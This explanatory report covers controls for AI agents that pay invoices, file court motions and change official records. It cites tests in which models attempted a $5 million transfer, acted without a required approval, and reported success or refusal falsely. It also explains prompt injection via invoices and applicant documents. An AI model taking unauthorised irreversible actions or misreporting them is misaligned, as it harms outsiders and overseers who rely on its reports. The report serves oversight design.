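# Stricter controls for AI agents that handle payments, client money, court filings and government records

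## From drafting a document to changing an official record

An AI agent is a system built on an AI model that plans steps and uses software tools to carry them out, whereas a simple chatbot only produces text. Businesses, law offices, courts and government agencies now give agents clerical and professional work. Much of this work produces a document, such as a meeting summary or a draft contract, that somebody reads before anything else happens. Other tasks end in a payment, a court filing or a new entry in a public register, and people outside the organisation then have to act on the result or accept its consequences. Regulators and professional bodies advise tighter controls for agents that pay, file or change records than for agents that draft. These controls determine which tasks an agent may be given, how much it may do without a person's approval, and what evidence of its actions the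 organisation keeps.

The organisations concerned include courts. Butler (2026), in *How to evolve toward agentic AI in legal settings*, describes a system in Palm Beach County, Florida, that identifies, classifies and routes the documents lawyers file, and has processed up to 5 million of them. Agents that people use at home belong to the subject only if they can reach a bank account or a filing system. For example, an assistant that compares shoe prices is included only if its owner lets it debit a current account.

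### How a model's output becomes an event

There is no generally agreed definition of an agent, though official descriptions overlap. FINRA, which supervises US brokerage firms, describes agents in *GenAI*, a chapter of its 2026 oversight report, as systems that plan, decide and act towards a goal "without predefined rules or logic programming". Older automation, such as a bank standing order, pays the same sum to the same account every month, whereas an agent can work out from an email what to pay, to whom and when. Most business deployments combine fixed rules with some freedom of choice, according to the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA).

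The model inside an agent produces only output, which takes effect through tool calls. *How tool use works*, part of Anthropic's documentation for its Claude models, describes the process. A developer first tells the model which operations are available and what details each one needs. A payment tool, for instance, might need a payee, an account number, an amount and an invoice number. To use the tool, the model outputs a structured block containing the tool's name and those details. The developer's software reads the block, runs the operation and returns the result, such as a confirmation or an error. The model then makes another tool call or gives a final answer, and the cycle repeats until the task ends. According to the documentation, "the model never runs anything on its own." Even for web search, which runs on Anthropic's servers, separate software carries out the operation.

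Every payment an agent makes therefore starts as a request, which software can refuse or hold for a person to review. A *proposed action* is a structured request designed for this check. It states exactly what the agent would do and has no effect until a person or a rule authorises it. The check is weaker when an agent operates a computer as a person does, by clicking and typing. A request to click on a spot on the screen also passes through a tool call, but it doesn't include the payee or the amount, so the software that receives it has little to check.

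Tools also differ in what they can read and change. A *system of record* is the database or register that others treat as the official version, such as a company's ledger, a court's docket or a benefits file. A clerk's private spreadsheet of unpaid bills is not one, because nobody else relies on it. *Write access* is permission to change a system of record or send something through it, not just read it. Replacing the bank account number on a supplier's file requires write access, even if no money moves that day.

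In January 2025, the US standards agency NIST gathered about 140 experts to discuss how to classify agents' tools. One scheme in NIST's *Lessons Learned from the Consortium*, published that August, grades permissions as read-only, constrained write or write, and separates trusted from untrusted environments. Both distinctions matter for office work. An agent that can only submit one kind of payment form through one interface can do far less than one with full access to the finance department's computer. An invoice comes from outside, so it may contain a *prompt injection*, text planted in material an agent reads so that the agent treats it as an instruction.

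### One invoice and one motion

Suppose a company receives an $8,400 invoice from a repair firm, and a lawyer in a federal civil case in San Francisco needs to file a motion, which is a written request for an order from the judge. An agent can help with both jobs, and they follow the same six steps.

| Step | The invoice | The motion |
|---|---|---|
| Read | The agent opens the invoice and finds the matching purchase order. | The agent reads the case file and the court's rules on format. |
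| Draft | It fills in a payment form. | It writes the motion and assembles the exhibits. |
| Propose | It submits a request to pay: payee, account, amount, invoice number. | It submits a request to file: final document, case number, type of filing. |
| Approve | Software compares the request with the company's limits, and a finance manager decides. | The responsible lawyer reads the motion and authorises the filing. |
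| Execute | Payment software instructs the bank, and the bank pays. **Takes effect on others.** | Filing software uploads the motion through the lawyer's account. **Takes effect on others.** |
| Record | The ledger shows the invoice as paid. | The docket shows the motion, and the other side's lawyers receive notice. |

Before approval, nothing has changed for the repair firm or the opposing party. If the form has a wrong amount or the motion cites a court decision that does not exist, the error is still in a draft, and whoever approves the action has a chance to catch it.

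The invoice takes effect when the bank acts on the instruction. The repair firm then has the money, and if the sum was wrong, the company has to ask for it back. IMDA lists payments among the irreversible actions that should wait for human approval. The ledger entry is made separately, so the ledger and the bank's records can differ. *Reconciliation* means comparing independent records of the same transactions to find such differences, as when a bookkeeper checks the ledger against the bank statement line by line.

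For the motion, execution and recording happen at the same time. *E-filing* means submitting documents to a court or agency through its electronic system, usually under a registered person's account. PACER's *File a Case*, the courts' own guide, explains that the US federal courts share one such system, CM/ECF, and that a court must approve each filer. Under the civil rules of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, a motion counts as filed once the clerk has received the whole document and the system has sent an automatic notice. The same event enters the motion on the docket, and the notice counts as delivery to the other side's registered lawyers.

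*Local Rule 7-3* of the same court gives the opponent 14 days to oppose a motion, starting when it is filed. Weekends within that period count under the federal rules, which the University of Iowa's *Title II. Commencing an Action; Service of Process, Pleadings, Motions, and Orders* reprints. Automatic delivery does not cover documents that open a lawsuit, so the filer must still serve those on the defendant separately.

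Filing a court document also binds the lawyer, because the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California treats a user ID and password as the registered lawyer's permanent electronic signature. A lawyer who lets someone else file with these credentials remains fully responsible for the document. An agent given that login can therefore sign in the lawyer's name. The State Bar of California's *Practical Guidance for the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) rules out autonomous filing.

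Law firms also hold money for clients and others in a *trust account*, a bank account separate from the firm's own. A house buyer's deposit, for example, may stay there until the sale closes. If the San Francisco case ends in a *legal settlement*, an agreement that ends a dispute, the defendant might pay $40,000 into the trust account of the claimant's lawyer, and the claimant might drop the suit in return. An agent can compare offers and draft terms while leaving the client free to refuse. But if it sends the acceptance, it may commit the client, and if it releases the $40,000, it moves money that doesn't belong to the firm.

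Goli Mahdavi, a practising lawyer, draws a similar line for contracts in Bloomberg Government's *Use Agentic AI Thoughtfully for Greatest Benefit in Legal Ops* (2025). Mahdavi calls the risk "minimal" when a system recommends terms, but sees substantial liability when it executes binding agreements. "Minimal" understates the risk when a hurried lawyer adopts a bad recommendation, though the lawyer at least has the chance to reject it.

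Offices that handle money have long relied on *segregation of duties*, the rule that whoever starts a transaction may not also approve, record and reconcile it. In a small firm, one employee might enter the invoices, the owner might approve them and an outside bookkeeper might check the accounts. An agent with broad write access could do all of these steps in seconds under a single login, and the firm would lose the safeguard of having different people do them.

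### Eligibility, authority thresholds and audit

Three controls keep that from happening. *Eligibility* means the rules on which tasks an organisation may give to an agent and which agents may have them. An *authority threshold* is the limit, set by amount, type of action or risk, above which the agent may not act without a named person's approval. Audit is how people find out what the agent did. It relies on an *audit trail*, a protected record of what the agent proposed, which rule applied, who approved the action and what then happened.

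For the repair invoice, a company might use only agents that cannot change suppliers' bank details, let them pay bills of up to $1,000 without approval, and keep every request and decision in a log that neither the agent nor the approver can edit. The $8,400 invoice would then go to the finance manager for approval. A *policy check*, ordinary software separate from the AI model, would apply the limit by allowing, refusing or escalating each proposed action under fixed rules. The company could make the limit stricter or looser. IMDA describes four levels of human involvement, from a person who approves every action to a person who only observes and may audit afterwards. At one intermediate level, the agent needs approval only at critical steps, such as a payment above a set amount.

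A case study in the same framework shows all three controls in use in an IT department. Dayos, an automation company, scored each type of internal support request by how severe an error would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. An agent handles about 60% of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer, and a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks. For another 30%, including changes to the list of accounts in the company's ledger, the agent diagnoses the problem and proposes a fix, but an engineer must approve it before anything runs. The agent is not allowed to handle the remaining 10%, which include changes to security settings and user permissions. Dayos reports saving $121,000 a year in licence fees but gives no error rates, so the case is better evidence that a company can run such tiers than that the tiers prevent mistakes.

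Accountants will recognise most of these controls. *The GAO Green Book*, by the training company Becker, gives approvals, reconciliations and segregation of duties as standard examples of control activities under the US government's internal control rules. The latest edition of those rules, GAO's *Standards for Internal Control in the Federal Government* (2025), took effect with fiscal year 2026 and emphasises preventive controls, which stop a bad transaction before it happens. Agents work faster than human staff, and nobody fully specifies in advance which steps they will choose.

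Drafting and internal tools usually have lighter controls. PwC Singapore, another of IMDA's cases, uses three coordinated agents to write sections of internal reports. Its main safeguard at the point of use is a rule that staff treat the text as a first draft and check it before anyone relies on it. Tencent's coding assistant reads files without asking for approval and, by default, needs one approval per session to edit them. Teams can loosen the settings further for low-risk work such as internal documentation. Summarising and extracting information is still the most common use of generative AI that FINRA found among brokerage firms, although Ruppert's *Emerging Trend in GenAI* lists agents that execute trades among the types those firms are beginning to explore.

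It is less clear how far the law itself distinguishes the two kinds of work. The law firm Snell & Wilmer, in *FINRA’s 2026 Oversight Report Signals a Supervisory Reckoning for Autonomous AI* (2025), reads FINRA as holding that a firm's duties shift materially once a system can act as well as generate content. FINRA itself, however, calls its rules technologically neutral and suggests only that agents "may call for" supervision specific to their type and scope. Ruppert, a senior FINRA official, adds that these observations create no new legal requirements. On that reading, a brokerage firm has the same supervision and record-keeping duties for a drafting tool as for a trading agent, but must do much more to meet them for the agent.

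An agent used only inside a company can still need strict controls. Terminal 3, a Hong Kong data-privacy company, runs a payroll agent for its own staff, and the agent's work ends in a bank transfer. Before each monthly run, the human resources director issues a digital credential that names the employee records the agent may use and the most it may transfer. Hardware outside the agent blocks anything beyond those terms and logs every step, including the blocked ones. A mistake would reach employees' bank accounts on payday, and Terminal 3 controls the agent as a payment system.

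## Why mistakes here cost more than mistakes in a draft

If an agent misreads $1,900 as $9,100 in a draft budget, the wrong figure stays on the page until a colleague spots it, but the same mistake in a payroll run sends the wrong amount to someone's bank account. Payments, filings and changes to official records have five features that make such mistakes more harmful, though some of these reasons are stronger than others. These actions are hard to reverse, they affect people who never agreed to the use of an agent, and they have legal force. Other people also copy from the record, and an agent can repeat one error very fast.

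### Undoing the act

*Designing for Doubt* (2026) points out that when an agent has tools, its mistakes change things outside the conversation and may be impossible to fix. An early mistake also limits later choices. For instance, an agent that has accepted a legal settlement can no longer negotiate its terms.

Many payment mistakes can be repaired. For example, a company that overpays a supplier can often get the money back by asking. *Revisable by Design* (2026), a theoretical paper on agents that receive new instructions partway through a task, classifies actions by how far they can be undone. Some actions change nothing, such as opening an invoice. Some have an exact inverse, such as renaming a file. Others allow only compensation, such as a refund minus bank fees, and a few don't allow even that. The paper proves that once an agent has taken an action without an exact inverse, no algorithm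 can avoid the resulting loss, though the proof follows almost directly from the definitions. A better model may choose the wrong action less often, but it cannot make that action easier to repair. For that, an organisation has to change the tools or the workflow, for example by holding irreversible steps until the end of a task.

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for restoring things exactly: someone recorded the earlier state in full, whoever made the change can restore that state without another person's help, and no outsider has seen, received or acted on the change. Suppose that on Thursday an agent replaces the bank account number on a supplier's file with a wrong one. The change meets all three conditions that day, because the old number is in the log, the agent has permission to restore it by itself, and nobody outside the company has seen or used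 the new one. On Friday the company pays its bills and $8,400 goes to a stranger, so correcting the file does not recover the money. Waghmare and Sufi add that reversibility is not a substitute for severity. A company can repay a worker whose wages went to the wrong account, but by then the worker may have missed a rent payment.

Models do not reliably pause before actions that are hard to undo. In one test from *AgentAbstain* (2026), a model attempted a $5 million transfer because the instruction included it, and only a lack of funds stopped the payment. In another, Google's Gemini 3 Flash deleted everything in a documents folder, including an archive it had just made, and reported success. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) describes a related failure in Qwen3.5-27B. In one test condition, the model's final message mentioned another matching item in 63% of the runs where it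 went ahead with a cancellation. By then the user could no longer choose between the two.

### Outsiders and legal force

A company that lets an agent draft its internal reports takes most of the risk itself and keeps the time saved. When an agent makes a payment, files a court document or changes a government record, much of the risk moves to a supplier, an opposing party or a benefits claimant, who did not choose the agent and cannot inspect its settings. A company that counts only its own losses will spend too little on preventing theirs. Their lack of consent is a weaker argument on its own, because suppliers never agree to a company's choice of clerk or accounting software either. Refunds and liability law can shift losses back to the company, but the outsider usually has to notice the error and complain first.

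Many of these acts also change somebody's legal position. If the opponent's lawyer in the San Francisco case relies on an agent that starts counting the 14 days too late, the opposition will be filed late and the judge may decide the motion without it. The lawyer can ask the judge to excuse the delay, which the federal rules allow in some circumstances, but the judge can refuse. Similarly, if a lender's agent is supposed to confirm one instalment on a $12,000 loan but instead sends the borrower a signed release of the whole debt, the lender has to persuade the borrower or a court to set the release aside.

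An organisation can break the law as soon as it sends an official notice. US law requires a lender that refuses credit to give the reasons it actually relied on. Guda, Kalaga and Vishnu (2026), in *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality*, consider a prompt injection in an applicant's documents that changes the result of an identity check. The refusal notice then gives reasons that differ from the real ones, and the lender may have broken the law even if the applicant suffers no further harm. Guda and colleagues conclude that the lender must be able to trace and correct individual decisions, as well as try to prevent such attacks.

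A missing approval is just as hard to supply afterwards. *No Task Fails Every Time* (Khurdi, 2026) distinguishes damage that a tool cannot undo, such as a deletion or a sent message, from damage caused by the agent acting without authority. In Khurdi's main test, an agent may not advance a change to an IT system until a review board has approved it. If the agent goes ahead anyway, someone can reset the status field, but that does not create the approval. The same is true when a law firm's agent accepts a settlement without the client's consent.

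Courts and agencies correct mistakes every day, but once an error has legal force, whoever made it usually needs a judge, an official or the other party to agree to the correction.

### Copied errors and repeated errors

Other people act on what they find in a system of record. Suppose an agent in a county office wrongly marks a mortgage as paid off in the property register. A bank checks the register and lends against the house, and a title company copies the entry into its own files. The county can correct its entry in a minute, but the bank has already made the loan and the title company still has the wrong copy.

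Repairs can also destroy good information. Waghmare and Sufi edited a text file with an agent's tool, added later work by another writer, and then restored the saved copy, which brought back the original text and erased the later work. In a similar database test, deleting a table that the agent had created also deleted a row that another writer had since added, and the database then looked as if nothing had happened. A more careful method undid the agent's edit and kept the other writer's work when the two were in separate paragraphs, but it did not try to resolve overlapping edits. The files and databases were small and artificial, so the tests show how this damage can happen but not how often it would happen in a real register.

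Errors can also be found sooner when a record is used heavily. An unpaid supplier will call within weeks, though an overpaid one may not report the mistake.

Speed matters most when many decisions depend on one faulty input. Guda and colleagues deployed agents to check the identity of applicants for a consumer credit product, and the system resolved about four in five cases on the same day. But the agents were still consulting an outdated policy, so they kept demanding extra verification from customers who no longer needed it. An internal audit, not security testing, uncovered the fault. Older automation has failed in the same way. The trading firm Knight Capital sent out a flood of unintended orders in 2012, and Australia's Robodebt scheme raised unlawful welfare debts. Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, points to a wider version of the risk: many agents run on the same few models,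 so a fault in one popular model spreads to every agent built on it.

An agent may not make the same misjudgement every time. Khurdi ran the same tasks many times and found that no model caused damage on every run of any task. A thousand identical mistakes are therefore more likely to come from a wrong policy, a wrong limit or a corrupted file than from the model's judgement of each case.

### The expected-loss formula

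A simple formula combines most of these reasons:

**Expected loss = actions × error rate × share not caught before taking effect × share not recovered × size of loss**

The figures below are invented and serve only to show how the terms interact.

| | Drafts | Payments |
|---|---|---|
| Actions | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Error rate | 2% | 0.1% |
| Share not caught before taking effect | 5% | 100% |
| Share not recovered | 100% | 60% |
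| Size of loss | $2,000 | $40,000 |
| **Expected loss** | **$2,000** | **$24,000** |

Suppose a drafting agent makes 20 errors. Reviewers catch 19 of them, and the one they miss costs the company $2,000. Over the same number of tasks, a payment agent makes one $40,000 error. Nobody catches it in time, and the company recovers $16,000, losing $24,000. The payment agent's error rate is one-twentieth of the drafting agent's, but its loss is 12 times larger, because its error involves 20 times as much money and no one checks its payments before they reach the bank.

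If a check caught nine in ten payment errors before the bank acted, the expected loss would fall to $2,400, close to the figure for drafts. To reach $2,000 through accuracy alone, the company would need an agent that made only one error in 12,000 payments. The three controls affect different terms of the formula. Eligibility rules reduce the number of risky actions, authority thresholds send the largest ones to a person who may catch an error, and a good audit trail helps the company find a mistake while it can still recover the money.

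The same average loss can come from occasional small errors or one rare, very large one. If each payment has its own 0.1% chance of going wrong, a batch of 1,000 will usually contain no more than one or two errors. If instead there is a 0.1% chance that a wrong rule ruins the entire batch, the expected loss is still $24,000, but the company could lose $24 million at once and have to close. The formula also adds up everyone's losses without showing who bears them, and it works better for harms with a price than for harms such as a family going a month without benefits.

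### How often agents take irreversible actions

Good data on this are scarce. The closest to a direct measurement is Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which used the company's Claude model to classify 998,481 tool calls sampled from customer traffic. About 0.8% of the calls, or roughly 8,000, appeared irreversible. Some human involvement appeared in 73%, which Anthropic treats as an upper bound because Claude sometimes detected a person where there was none.

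The 0.8% figure is probably a poor guide to a finance department. Almost half the calls came from software engineering, and at most a few percent came from finance. Sampling single calls also gives more weight to long jobs with many small edits. An agent that looks up 99 things before each payment would have a rate of only 1%, even though every task ends in a payment. Anthropic counts emails to customers as irreversible actions, and it could not tell whether the trades Claude ordered went through. The data also cover only one provider and predate much of 2026.

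Stein, of the UK AI Security Institute, counted the tools available to agents. The share of downloads that went to tools for taking action, rather than reading or analysing, rose from 27% in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. Public tool packages that can make payments rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* notes that many of these payment tools handle cryptocurrency, where transactions may be irreversible. Downloads are a rough guide to use, since a developer may install a payment tool and never send a payment with it.

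Waghmare and Sufi gave 536 tools draft labels in five classes, based on how far someone could undo their effects, and put 115 of them, about 21%, in the least recoverable class. When one of the two researchers reviewed 148 of the tools with AI assistance, the new rating matched the draft for only 75 and was stricter for 67. The two studies of tools suggest that agents can increasingly take irreversible actions, but they don't show how often agents in banks, law firms or public offices do so.

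### Agents that make fewer errors than clerks

An agent's low error rate is a reason to give it a clerk's work, but not to remove the second approval on payments. Suppose, again with invented figures, that clerks get 0.5% of payments wrong, five times the agent's rate. Without a second check, expected losses on 1,000 payments would be $120,000 for clerks and $24,000 for the agent. In an office with segregation of duties, however, a second person approves what the clerk enters. If that person catches nine errors in ten, the clerks' expected losses fall to $12,000, half those of the unchecked agent. The same check would reduce the agent's expected losses to $2,400. The agent's advantage also shrinks if it handles more payments than the clerks did, since five times as many payments at a fifth of the error rate produce just as many mistakes.

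More capable models appear to cause less damage. Khurdi put nine models through 2,128 test runs and compared the database before and after each run. The smallest model caused irreversible damage on 7 of 20 tasks, and the most capable, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, on only one. That task was the IT change that needed a board's approval, and Opus 4.6 went ahead without it in 5 of 32 runs. At that rate, a single test would miss the fault 84% of the time, and ten tests would all miss it about 18% of the time. In some runs, models from one family made the change but reported that they had refused it, so a reviewer who relied on the agent's own account would have recorded those runs as safe.

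Newer models may well do better than Opus 4.6, and Khurdi's tests did not compare models with human clerks. A company would have good reason to raise its approval limit after many thousands of accurate live payments, but not after a few clean trial runs.

### Drafts, internal tools and the Binance theft

Drafting errors can also do harm, as when lawyers have submitted drafts with invented citations to courts. If reviewers missed half of the drafting errors in the example instead of 5%, the expected loss would rise from $2,000 to $20,000, almost as much as for payments. Lighter controls on drafting make sense only if a competent person reads the draft before anyone relies on it.

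Internal tools can cause losses without sending anything outside the organisation. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (2026) examines safety failures of AI coding assistants, which many companies treat as internal tools. Data loss occurred in 31.1% of the failures, and 48 incidents led to direct financial loss, mostly because the agent ordered more computing capacity than the job needed. These figures cover only known failures, so they do not measure how often coding assistants fail.

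Attackers can also use an internal tool to reach money that the tool was never meant to handle. In October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. According to the exchange's own account, summarised in *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026), the attackers spent five months getting into employees' computers, partly by posing as a recruiter. They then used one of Binance's internal AI tools to help them take over the systems of two more developers. Nine days later, they used stolen credentials to drain the exchange's wallets.

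In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, Ori Segal, who heads the security company Cybore, describes the exchange's AI tool as the only new element. Every other step relied on familiar methods, including reused passwords and an overly broad permission, and in Segal's words "none of it required a model." The case is weak evidence that AI agents are dangerous when they make payments, since the money was released with stolen credentials and not by an agent. It better supports the view that an organisation should consider what a tool can reach as well as what it is for, because a rule that covered only payment agents would not have applied here.

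The aftermath also shows how hard it is to recover a loss. By 3 November, Binance counted about $2.85 billion, or 45% of the total, as frozen or intercepted. CBS News' *How hard is it to recover the $6.3 billion hackers stole* warns that getting all of the funds back "won't be easy." Binance has promised to cover its customers' losses, so the exchange would bear the cost.

### Tiers by sector or by action

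An organisation that wants stricter controls for some work could set them by sector or department, with tight rules for finance, legal and government work and looser ones elsewhere. This is easy to administer and follows the existing boundaries between regulators, but it puts some agents in the wrong tier. An agent that summarises meetings for a bank's treasury team would face strict controls, while one that runs payroll from the human resources department might not.

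The alternative is to base controls on the action an agent takes. Stein suggests that developers and regulators could require a person to authenticate consequential actions such as large transfers and legal registrations. Palacio, drawing on experience in a California county's IT department, takes a similar position in *Why Agentic AI Needs Controls*. Palacio would apply the controls used in financial systems to agents generally and require human approval before any high-impact or irreversible action. Mahdavi, writing for Bloomberg Government, warns that a company could overregulate its spam filter while underestimating the bot that interviews its job applicants.

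Tiering by action is also hard because people disagree about the labels, as the review of Waghmare and Sufi's ratings showed, and some tools are difficult to classify. Stein observes that a tool that transfers cryptocurrency poses an obvious risk, but a tool that controls a web browser can do almost anything, and such general-purpose tools made up half of downloads by early 2026.

Harmless actions can also combine into a harmful one, as when an agent reads a confidential file and then sends an ordinary message. Using recorded runs, Waghmare and Sufi tested a rule that requires approval for anything an agent sends out after reading data, unless the destination is on an approved list. The rule would have held all 29 attack actions the researchers could identify, compared with 18 for a simpler rule that separates reading from writing. It added only nine approval requests across 1,209 harmless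 runs. All 11 additional detections depended on treating a visit to a web page as a possible leak, so the result may not apply in other settings.

The sector still matters because it changes the legal meaning of an action. A $40,000 transfer from a company's own account and a $40,000 transfer from a trust account look identical to the bank, but in the second a lawyer is moving someone else's money. The most defensible approach is to base controls on the action, then tighten them where the sector's law adds a duty or the tool can reach systems that move money. The treasury team's meeting summariser would then have light controls, unless it ran under a login that could also release payments.

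## Eligibility: which tasks and which agents are admitted

Before giving work to an agent, an organisation decides whether any agent should do the task and whether this particular agent should. A law firm might let agents draft letters but bar every agent from accepting offers. It might also let a well-tested agent make small payments, but not an assistant that an employee downloaded last week. OpenClaw, for example, is an open-source personal assistant that launched with limited security controls. IMDA advises organisations not to run it unmodified in systems that handle financial transactions, which rules out even small payments.

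### Five classes of task

"Paying a supplier" is too broad to classify because its steps have very different consequences. Each step is easier to sort into one of five classes.

| Class | What the agent may do | Supplier invoice | Civil lawsuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read | Look at records without changing them | Open the invoice and the purchase order | Read the case file |
| Draft | Prepare work that a person will check | Fill in the payment form | Write a motion |
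| Propose | Submit a request that waits for a person's approval | Ask to replace the supplier's bank account number | Ask to file the finished motion |
| Execute within limits | Act alone below a threshold | Pay a matched invoice of up to $1,000 | Save a court notice in the case folder |
| Never delegate | Nothing, because a person must do it | Raise the agent's own payment limit | Decide whether the client should settle |

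IMDA does not prescribe such a list, but the risk factors in its framework explain most of the sorting. One factor is reversibility, and IMDA warns that a change may be hard to reverse if it triggers further obligations, such as a contract or a sale. Marking an order as accepted changes one field in a database, but the customer may then have a right to the goods. That step therefore belongs with proposals, even though the software could quickly change the field back.

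A task may also need to stay in a lower class because of its effects on outsiders. Bank of Singapore, a private bank owned by OCBC, uses agents to draft memos on where a customer's wealth came from, based on documents such as tax filings and company reports. The agents do not decide whether to accept the customer, and human reviewers check the financial details and approve the memo. The bank could easily correct a mistake in its own file, but a customer it turned away because of that mistake would probably never see the memo or know what to dispute.

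Some tasks also need judgment that nobody can write down as a rule. For example, whether $40,000 is enough to settle a lawsuit depends partly on how the client feels about going to trial. Other tasks need no judgment, and IMDA points out that ordinary fixed-rule software may suit them better than an agent. A standing order, for example, can pay the rent without reading emails, which an agent could misread.

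Read access needs limits too. IMDA treats access to sensitive data as a risk in itself, and a greater one if the agent retains memory between sessions. A law firm's agent that remembers one client's files could reveal something from them while working for that client's competitor.

Organisations can reconsider some of the tasks they exclude. Dayos, for instance, plans to review its ban on agents changing security settings as safeguards improve. Good performance is no reason to lift other exclusions. An agent that could raise its own limit or edit its own log would disable the controls meant to catch its mistakes. The decision to settle a case belongs to the client, even if the agent negotiates well.

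The drug company MSD sorts its agents into five levels of autonomy and sends only those at the higher levels to a full technical review. This is quicker than reviewing every step of every agent, but a company that looks only at autonomy could skip the full review for an agent that follows a rigid script and pays the wrong people.

### Singapore's framework and the MAS guidelines

Josephine Teo, Singapore's minister for digital development and information, launched the IMDA framework in Davos on 22 January 2026. MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), the ministry's announcement, calls it the world's first comprehensive guide for companies to deploying agents responsibly. The January version based an agent's risk on what it can do, whether its actions can be reversed, and how much freedom it has. In May, after feedback from more than 60 companies,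 IMDA added the complexity of the whole system and the use of outside vendors' products.

The framework separates the severity of a failure from its likelihood, since one can be high when the other is low. Suppose one agent pays staff from an internal list and another pays invoices that arrive by email. A wrong payment of $5,000 is equally severe for both, but the invoice agent is more likely to make one because anyone can send it a document containing a prompt injection.

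The framework is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do, according to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*. In August, a member of parliament asked whether the government would make requirements mandatory for high-consequence uses. The reply, published by MDDI (2026), referred developers to the January framework. By October the government was studying stronger safeguards for high-risk uses, according to CNA's *Singapore studying stronger safeguards for high-risk AI uses* (2026).

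Financial firms face more specific expectations. On 7 October 2026 the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, issued guidelines on managing AI risk. They cover all financial institutions and all forms of AI. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks regulation, lists agents among the forms covered. Xinhua's *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions* (2026) summarises the main expectations: clear accountability, risk assessment throughout a system's life, control of outside vendors' AI, and effort in proportion to the risk.

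In a consultation draft, the Monetary Authority of Singapore proposed that firms keep a complete inventory of their AI uses and rate how much each one matters, according to Chambers' *Fintech 2026*, a legal guide. The rating would depend on the possible consequences of failure or misuse, the system's complexity, and how heavily the firm relies on it. The draft guidelines do not list permitted tasks, so each firm still has to decide which ones to admit.

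*MAS issues AI risk management guidelines for Singapore finance sector* (Tan, 2026) reports that the sections on oversight and risk-management systems apply from 7 October 2027, and those on life-cycle controls and staff capability by 7 October 2028. MAS also plans to ask the industry in 2027 what further guidance it needs on agents. CNA's *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines* (2026) reports that firms are accountable for AI that others develop or run for them, so a bank cannot leave the assessment to its supplier in the meantime.

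US banks have less guidance. Guda and colleagues point out that US regulators revised their main guidance on model risk in April 2026 but left out generative and agentic AI as too new and fast-moving. Banks must rely on their general risk-management practices for these systems.

### Registering an agent

An inventory of uses is of little help if nobody can tell which agent did what. For an agent that pays repair invoices, a company's register might contain this entry:

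| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Identity | AP-014, a login that no person or other agent shares |
| Owner | The finance manager, who can switch the agent off |
| Purpose | Match repair invoices with purchase orders and pay those of up to $1,000 |
| Expiry | 31 March 2027, unless the owner renews it |
| Credentials | Can read purchase orders and submit payments; cannot edit supplier files or user permissions |

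IMDA recommends giving each agent a unique identity that other software can verify, and using one central system to issue and track these identities. The record should also show whether the agent acted independently or for a particular user. IMDA would allow the responsible party to be a person, a department or a supervising agent. For payments and filings, a named person is the better choice because someone has to answer to the client or the regulator. The EU's AI Act requires that the people overseeing a high-risk system have the authority to stop it. Guda and colleagues conclude that an agent with no such person breaches this rule even if nothing goes wrong. The Act's high-risk duties begin on 2 December 2027 for credit scoring.

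An expiry date ends the access of agents that people have forgotten. Suppose an accountant sets up an agent to help close the books in January, then leaves the company in May. Without an expiry date, the agent may still have access to the ledger in December, with nobody watching for misuse.

IMDA also advises users not to give an agent more access than they have themselves. This limit barely restricts an agent in a small firm where the owner has access to everything, so the agent's credentials should be based on its stated purpose. Separate logins do not guarantee segregation of duties. If the same manager controls both the agent that enters invoices and the agent that approves them, that manager can still get a false invoice approved.

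Guda and colleagues describe agents for checking loan applicants that ran on service accounts, which are logins for software instead of people. These accounts had far more access than any single task needed, and access reviews found some permissions that no role could justify. The firm's system for granting access was designed for human employees with set duties and had no way to describe an agent with one narrow, temporary task. The reviewers did not find that any agent had misused a tool, but the excess access was still a control failure. Guda and colleagues argue that a regulated firm must be able to show both that an agent did not exceed its task and that it could not have done so. The evidence comes from one deployment, described by people who worked on it, but any company whose access system is built around job titles could have the same problem.

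### Bank logins and "Know Your Agent"

Consumers face a similar problem when they give an agent their own banking password. Chia Der Jiun, the managing director of MAS, advised against this at the Singapore FinTech Festival on 19 November 2026. *MAS to develop Know Your Agent protocol for finance* (Tan, 2026) quotes him as saying there is "insufficient assurance of safety."

When a customer shares their password with an agent, the bank can't tell the two apart. It cannot apply a lower limit to the agent, and the customer may have to change the password to shut the agent out. The bank also doesn't know whether the agent is following the customer's instructions, as Chia said in the speech reported in AsiaOne's *Don’t give AI agents your financial accounts login details* (2026). If an agent is told to pay a $90 electricity bill and sends $900, it is unclear who should bear the loss.

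MAS plans to develop a common protocol called "Know Your Agent". The name echoes the "know your customer" checks banks already make on people. The protocol would let a bank identify an agent and learn whom it represents, what it is authorized to do, where it comes from and how reliable it is. The bank could then set terms for the agent and give it a separate, secure channel. The protocol is part of the next phase of SAFR, a MAS initiative on checking agents' actions before they take effect.

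For the electricity bill, the customer might authorise payments of up to $150 a month to one company. The bank could then refuse the $900 payment without locking the customer out. It could not detect a wrong payment of $140 to the right company, because an agent with a verified identity and a clear mandate can still make mistakes. Information about reliability would help only if someone other than the seller had tested the agent. Court and government accounts have the same password problem, and the rules on who may hold an account vary.

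### The number of clean trials

Before an agent may act alone, the organisation needs evidence that it rarely makes mistakes. A short run of successes proves surprisingly little. If an agent gets a fraction *p* of cases wrong, and the cases are independent, its chance of completing *n* cases without an error is:

**(1 − p)ⁿ**

The highest error rate still plausible after *n* clean trials is the *p* at which the chance of a clean run, (1 − *p*)^*n*, equals 5%. That rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or about **3/*n*** when *n* is reasonably large. After 20 clean trials, the error rate could still be as high as 14%. After 299, it is below 1% with 95% confidence, because an agent with an error rate of 1% or more would complete 299 trials without an error less than one time in 20.

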